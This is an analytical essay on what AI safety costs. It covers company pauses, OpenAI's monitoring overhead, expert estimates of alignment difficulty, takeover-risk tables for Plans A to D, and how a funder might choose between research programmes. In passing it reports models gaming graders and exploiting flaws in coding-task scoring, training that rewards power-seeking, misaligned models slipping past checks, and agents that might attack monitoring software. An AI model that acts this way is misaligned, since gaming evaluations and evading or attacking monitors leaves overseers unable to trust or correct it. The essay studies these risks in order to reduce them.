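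On 18 November, critics of Anthropic signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement and also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

The critics say that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. They could be right even if Anthropic is right about competition, since a company that believes a lone pause is useless could still race less hard. If the critics are also right that Anthropic should have kept its promise, then it should have accepted an expensive obligation. It doesn't follow that the market would have rewarded it for doing so.

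### A fifth more computing

After the July accident, OpenAI began to monitor far more of what its models do. In August it estimated that the extra monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work, and it is not a percentage of all the computing used in training, which includes more than running the model. If a training run spends $50 million on running a model and $50 million on updating it, monitoring adds $10 million, or 10 percent, to the total.

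OpenAI's estimated cost of monitoring Astra is moderate compared with other careful engineering. The separate check on the Space Shuttle's software took about 3 percent of the software budget, while proving a new kernel correct would add 300 percent to the labour of building it. Astra was not yet on sale when OpenAI gave its estimate, so the monitoring cost fell on work inside the company, and no customer could avoid it by switching to a cheaper supplier.

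But the 20 percent pays for monitoring models that OpenAI can't be sure are aligned, not for making them aligned, and the expense recurs every time OpenAI runs them. The argument for costly safety predicts this kind of expense, for a check that makes up for missing knowledge. The check has been fairly cheap so far, though OpenAI doesn't present it as sufficient by itself and also relies on alignment training and security.

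Computing power was also scarce. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so popular, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that is turning customers away loses sales when it uses processors for safety, so monitoring could cost it more than the electricity and equipment.

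The 20 percent also excludes any research time lost to safety checks. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before letting more of its own staff use the model. That could slow the company's research, because its AI agents can now do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. If a new model would let 1,000 researchers get 20 percent more done, delaying their access by two weeks would lose as much work as one researcher does in 400 weeks.

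OpenAI had made an earlier attempt to reserve computing power for safety. In July 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The two 20 percent figures are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly. But in 2023 no accident had made the danger obvious, and the research wasn't meant to make the next product safe to release.

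Neither figure shows how much a company spends on safety overall. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because a company that wanted to look careful could count all its honesty research as safety spending, including the part that customers pay for.

### Wanting rivals to pay too

OpenAI's executives now want their rivals to take on some of these burdens too. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. Lehane also asked Congress to set mandatory safety rules for the few companies developing the most capable models. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. It changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

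That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed with staff a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later proposed common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each agreed level of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of their post, they argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They said that OpenAI's own pauses had hurt its competitive position.

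Lehane also makes the incentive argument. He writes that strong safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption" of AI. But if customers insisted on those safeguards, OpenAI's rivals would have to provide them even if Congress passed no law. His request for a law suggests that he expects some safety to cost more than customers will pay.

A developer might also want a law even if it finds safety profitable, because an accident at one careless rival could damage the whole industry's reputation. Asking for the law would cost the developer less than following it, and if it had already paid for safeguards, it would gain an advantage when its rivals had to buy them in a hurry.

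OpenAI paused on its own more than once in 2026, so it accepts some disadvantages that its rivals avoid. Its wish for common rules would make sense if those disadvantages have been bearable so far and the company expects them to grow. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but that neither was stopping. By then, the leading companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development.

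Some of the more demanding safety measures are still only proposals. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally each document would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft.

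If companies adopted the proposal, they would have to pay for staff time and accept delays with every such run. Writing the safety case would be cheap, but a strict version of the rule could be very expensive, because the company would have to leave the model untrained if nobody could write a convincing one.

Altman and Brockman want the first common check to cover how well people can monitor a model. That check may become harder to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

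### Other reasons to slow down

Safety was rarely the only reason for these decisions, so we can't tell from them how much a company would pay for safety alone. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, letting in customers one at a time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Former researchers had been warning the public about the dangers of AI, and some employees had resigned. Computing power was also short, so a pause in training may have left more of it for paying customers.

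The evidence also comes from only two companies, and largely from their own statements. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" without giving an amount. Companies have good reason to publicise the safeguards they adopt but not the ones they reject. If managers consider ten safeguards and privately reject the four most expensive, the public hears only about the other six. Anthropic's decision became known because the company withdrew a public promise.

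No company has yet faced the choice that the two sides disagree about most, which is whether to adopt a safety method that researchers know to be sufficient but that, for example, triples the cost of development. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and had a replacement before the end of November. Anthropic refused to guarantee a pause that might have given it time to find a sufficient method. These decisions are little evidence of whether either company would adopt such an expensive method before a law required its rivals to do the same.

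## Expert estimates and the choice between cheap and costly methods

People who fund safety research have to make decisions before they see what companies will pay for, so they rely partly on what experts expect. Experts have written a good deal about how hard alignment is, but much less about what a solution would cost to use.

### Hard, by most accounts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Some of them read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system might pursue a goal that doesn't quite match human values, with terrible results. Of those who answered, 57 percent thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 54 percent called it very important or among the most important in the field. But they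 did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

Someone could have chosen "much harder" whether they expected a simple trick that takes decades to find, like ReLU, or an endless series of expensive checks.

Many AI researchers also know little about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics. Fewer than half knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight. The safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning. It isn't obvious which group would be better at estimating the resources a solution would require.

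Specialists who work on alignment every day disagree too. Leike called a recent essay *Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable*, a title that Bowkis and colleagues list among the references of their own, gloomier paper. Hubinger is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls the odds he gave in early 2024 for three ways that training might produce a catastrophically misaligned system:

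- Learning to predict text might be enough by itself (5 to 10 percent, which he has since cut to between 1 and 5).
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from its reading (10 to 15 percent).
- Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward a system for gathering resources and power (20 to 25 percent).

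The last of these still worries him most, because companies had done little such training when he wrote but were clearly moving towards it. He thinks the misaligned characters seen so far were the easy kind, because they wrote down their bad intentions where anyone could read them.

Hubinger doesn't estimate what a solution would cost, but one of his arguments bears on it. He argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but that it isn't clear it can get better at not *thinking* about the act. If he is right, testing behaviour will get harder as models improve, while inspecting their internal workings might not, and a developer who switched to inspection could avoid some of the rising cost.

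In his latest warning, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Three years would leave very little time to find a cheap method, since an insight that takes 30 years on average has only about a 10 percent chance of turning up in three.

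Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is one of the few to say outright that safety will add to the cost of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he compares it to the seat belts and airbags that make a safe car cost more than an unsafe one. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. Developers might have to stop several times, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Five stops of two months each would take ten months, which is longer than many companies' lead over their rivals. He expects a decade to be enough if aligned AIs do most of the research, but doubts it would be enough if people had to do it alone.

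### Catching mistakes instead of preventing them

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes the most developed case that existing methods could be enough, at least for a while. Under its proposal, developers would train a model with today's methods, then check it for misalignment in about six largely independent ways, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If a check found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again.

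The proposal covers systems about as capable as human experts. It assumes that current training can align such systems under good conditions, that this training will sometimes fail, and that some known technique would detect a dangerous failure in time. It does not involve understanding alignment well enough to predict whether an attempt will work. Anthropic has already used a small version of this loop of testing and retraining. Tests of unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model exploiting flaws in the scoring of coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed the problem.

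This may be cheap, but the cost depends on how often training succeeds. Suppose half of all attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass the checks, and one in 100 misaligned models also passes. The developer will need about two attempts on average, and the model that finally passes has a 99 percent chance of being aligned. At $20 million per attempt, the total cost is about $40 million.

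If alignment is harder, and only one attempt in 100 works, the developer would need about 50 attempts, costing $1 billion, and the model that passes would be as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Better checks, which miss only one misaligned model in 10,000, would bring the chance that it is aligned back to 99 percent. But they would also reject nearly all the misaligned models that used to pass, so the developer would need about 100 attempts, costing $2 billion.

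These calculations treat each attempt as independent. Developers should learn something from each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. But repeated attempts could also favour models that happen to evade the particular checks being used. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that excellent checks might stay reliable through thousands of attempts, and poor ones through only a handful.

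Anthropic's plan is a leading proposal for making do with available methods, but under the heading "No Free Lunch" the company concedes that aligning even a human-level model could turn out to be enormously slow and expensive. In that case the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time. Anthropic also expects the approach to start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning about safety, and hopes that aligned AI researchers will have found another one by then.

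### What more time might buy

Few people have tried to estimate how much risk a given delay would remove. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, did so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He described four situations that differ in how much the people in charge are willing to give up for safety, and estimated the chance of an AI takeover in each.

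In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors reused the letters in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a story about how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. Co-author Eli Lifland made his own estimates, which Hamamoto (2026) presents in *What Is AI 2040?*. The last column of the table converts his estimated chances of avoiding a takeover into chances of a takeover.

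| Plan | Political will, as Greenblatt described it | Time for safety | Takeover risk, Greenblatt | Takeover risk, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race | About 10 years | 7% | 28% |
| B | The US government makes protecting its companies' lead a top security priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 50% |
| C | The leading company spends much of its lead on safety, with little help from government | 2 to 9 months | 20% | 60% |
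| D | The leading company doesn't take the risk very seriously, but 10 to 30 of its staff do | Almost none, though staff get about 3% of computing power | 45% | 75% |

The two sets of plans don't match exactly. Lifland's Plan B, for instance, includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Still, both men think more willingness to make sacrifices for safety means less risk, and neither thinks even ten years makes the risk small.

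Greenblatt and Lifland disagree about where most of the benefit comes from, which matters more for the choice between methods. By Greenblatt's figures, going from Plan D to Plan C removes 25 percentage points of risk for a few months' delay, while going from C to A removes only 13 more and takes about a decade. On those numbers, a single careful company could achieve most of the available risk reduction with a short delay. Lifland thinks the move from D to C removes 15 points and the move from B to A removes 22. If he is right, the expensive international agreement would reduce risk more than anything a company could do alone.

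The plans differ in more than time, so neither column shows what extra time alone would achieve. A company willing to give up nine months would probably also run its experiments more carefully and listen to its safety staff. Forcing a careless company to give up nine months might achieve much less.

The plans also differ in the resources they give safety research. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan D, it gets about 200 researcher-years and 500,000 years of work by a standard AI chip. Under Plan A, it gets a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years, or 5,000 times as much human research and 200,000 times as much computing. Lifland's risk estimate is 75 percent under Plan D and 28 percent under Plan A.

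All of these numbers are judgements, since nobody can run Plan C repeatedly and count the takeovers. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures. People who worked on *AI 2040* together for months still gave very different risks for Plan C. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt said about 20 percent, Brendan Halstead about a third, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen about 70 percent. Lifland gave about 50 percent in the main document and 60 percent in his comparison. For Plan A, the individual authors' estimates run from 19 to 30 percent, roughly three to four times Greenblatt's figure from the year before.

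A funder can therefore use the table to see which beliefs would justify a long delay, but shouldn't put a figure like 13 percent into a budget as if it were a measurement.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, often uses a simpler model of these choices, which he explains in the organization's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer wants its AI to be useful and will give up only so much usefulness for safety. As with Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, people who want more safety can either invent techniques that provide more safety for each unit of lost usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing the safety budget. At the extreme, the developer would not build a system at all.

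Suppose a developer could adopt three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Usefulness lost | Takeover risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI reviews the agents' riskiest actions | 2% | 5 points |
| Agents do research only on isolated computers | 4% | 4 points |
| Outsiders run a long public programme of tests before each release | 6% | 3 points |

A developer willing to give up 6 percent of usefulness adopts the AI reviewer and the isolated computers, which together remove 9 points of risk. If its staff persuade it to give up 12 percent, it adopts all three and removes 12 points. Researchers could get the same result without persuading anybody, by halving the cost of every safeguard. (The example assumes that costs and benefits simply add up.)

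The model fits a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a more reckless rival is a year behind. It can also fit a developer that doesn't share those beliefs. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit unless the company spends 6 percent on safety, and they get to choose the safeguards, they will choose the ones that remove the most risk for the money.

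Oddly, capabilities research can lead a developer to do more work on safety. A developer that is further ahead gains less from each additional week of progress, so it gives up less by spending that week on safety. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice because discoveries leak to rivals.

The model fails when a company adopts safeguards to satisfy people who judge safety differently. Suppose a regulator requires the public tests because they are easy to explain and verify. The developer still gives up 6 percent of usefulness but removes 3 points of risk instead of 9. Halving the usefulness lost to the AI reviewer would not help here, because the regulator doesn't require the reviewer and the developer has already given up as much usefulness as it will.

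A bigger budget may not help either. If the public gets angrier, the company might spend another 6 percent on whatever calms people down. Shlegeris worries that such pressure could lead to spending on safety theatre or unrelated problems. This resembles Dai's worry about problems that decision-makers can't understand, except that here the decision-makers are pushing hard for safety and still getting the wrong kind.

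In principle, a regulator could avoid the problem by limiting the risk itself and letting each company find the cheapest way to stay under the limit. Shlegeris thinks this is implausible. He expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year, and he thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than choosing which of those levels to allow. If a law does set a limit, he expects companies to claim compliance using inaccurate risk assessments.

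Redwood Research therefore favours considering both what a technique costs and how easily outsiders can demand it and check that a half-hearted company has used it. Shlegeris still thinks a few people inside AI companies could reduce risk a lot with cheap techniques, but he is now less keen on relying on this and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. One reader doubted that cheap techniques would keep working, since AI agents that are good at hacking might attack the monitoring software.

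### How to spend $100 million

Imagine a charity with $100 million that must choose between two programmes. One would search for a cheap alignment method that nobody has found yet. The other would prepare a costly one, perhaps a combination of machine-checked proofs and tight restrictions, so that it is ready if a law or treaty ever requires it. The charity gives these probabilities to four possibilities:

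| What is true about alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 25% |
| A cheap method exists, but nobody has discovered it | 30% |
| Only a costly method suffices | 30% |
| Nothing available suffices | 15% |

The probabilities are invented, but serious people hold each of these views. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states the most pessimistic one in its title.

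If a cheap method exists, suppose the grant raises the chance of finding it in time by 10 percentage points, and developers would then adopt it 80 percent of the time. They might not always bother, because customers can't see the failures it prevents. The chance that the search leads developers to use a sufficient method is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

The costly method needs less inspiration, so suppose the same money raises the chance that it is ready in time by 30 points. Suppose too that it would work even in the world where a cheaper method lies undiscovered. That gives it two of the four possibilities, with a combined probability of 60 percent. But companies won't adopt it unless they have to, and the charity gives only a 10 percent chance that a law or agreement will ever make them. The chance that preparation pays off is

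0.60 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

The search wins, but not by much. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the answer can reverse.

| Change | Search for a cheap method | Prepare a costly one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| The chance of a law or agreement is 15%, not 10% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| The grant raises the chance of finding a cheap method by 5 points, not 10 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
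| Developers adopt a cheap method only half the time | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| A cheap method has a 15% chance of existing, and "only a costly method suffices" rises to 45% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Half of all laws and agreements collapse too early | 2.4% | 0.9% |

With the other numbers fixed, preparation becomes the better choice once the chance of a law or agreement exceeds about 13 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent in its comparison of plans, while 80,000 Hours reports the *AI 2040* range as 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Both ranges include 13 percent. A national law would also count if it bound enough of the companies that matter, which raises the chance.

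Most expert surveys measure opinions about how hard alignment is, but those opinions have little effect on this choice. Suppose the charity becomes much more optimistic, doubles the chance that current methods suffice to 50 percent, and shrinks the other three in proportion. Both programmes lose a third of their value, falling to 1.6 and 1.2 percent, and the search still wins. It would win by the same ratio if the charity became much more pessimistic and moved that probability to "nothing available suffices". Either change could persuade the charity to spend its money on something else, but neither would help it choose between the two programmes. That choice depends on how likely a cheap method is compared with a costly one, and on whether anybody would use either.

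Existing rankings of research leave out the cost of using a method. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to assess 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research, and scored the promise of each by multiplying its importance by its tractability (how readily researchers could make progress). These scores are useful for judging discovery costs. But a method that triples the price of every training run could score as well as one that adds 1 percent, so a charity that followed the ranking might fund an excellent method that no company would adopt.

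An agreement also has to last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, says he thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart. The main American and Russian nuclear arms treaties held for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Hidden computers and better chips would also make cheating easier with time. He concludes that the countries should aim to finish the necessary work within a decade or two. That might be long enough if the safety tax peaks and then falls, as Cotton-Barratt predicts. If the costly method is needed forever, the last row of the table may be too favorable to it.

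Preparation could make a law more likely. Astral Codex Ten borrows an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Legislators frightened by an accident can't require a method that doesn't exist. If they would act 15 percent of the time with a finished method available and 10 percent of the time without one, the charity should use 15 percent in its calculation, which makes preparation the better choice.

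The charity could also campaign for the law directly. Suppose $100 million would raise the chance of such a law by 2 percentage points, and the costly method already has a 40 percent chance of being ready. In the two possibilities where the method would work, the campaign adds 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.02, or about 0.5 percent. The campaign also helps if no available method suffices, because a law requiring a sufficient method would then prevent deployment. That adds another 0.3 percent, provided regulators can tell that no method is good enough, and the result is what Carlsmith calls costly non-failure. The total of 0.8 percent is well below that of either research programme. But if somebody else pays to prepare the costly method and its chance of being ready rises to 70 percent, the campaign's total rises to 1.1 percent. The campaign and the preparation of the costly method each make the other more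 valuable, so a charity that evaluates them separately will underrate both.
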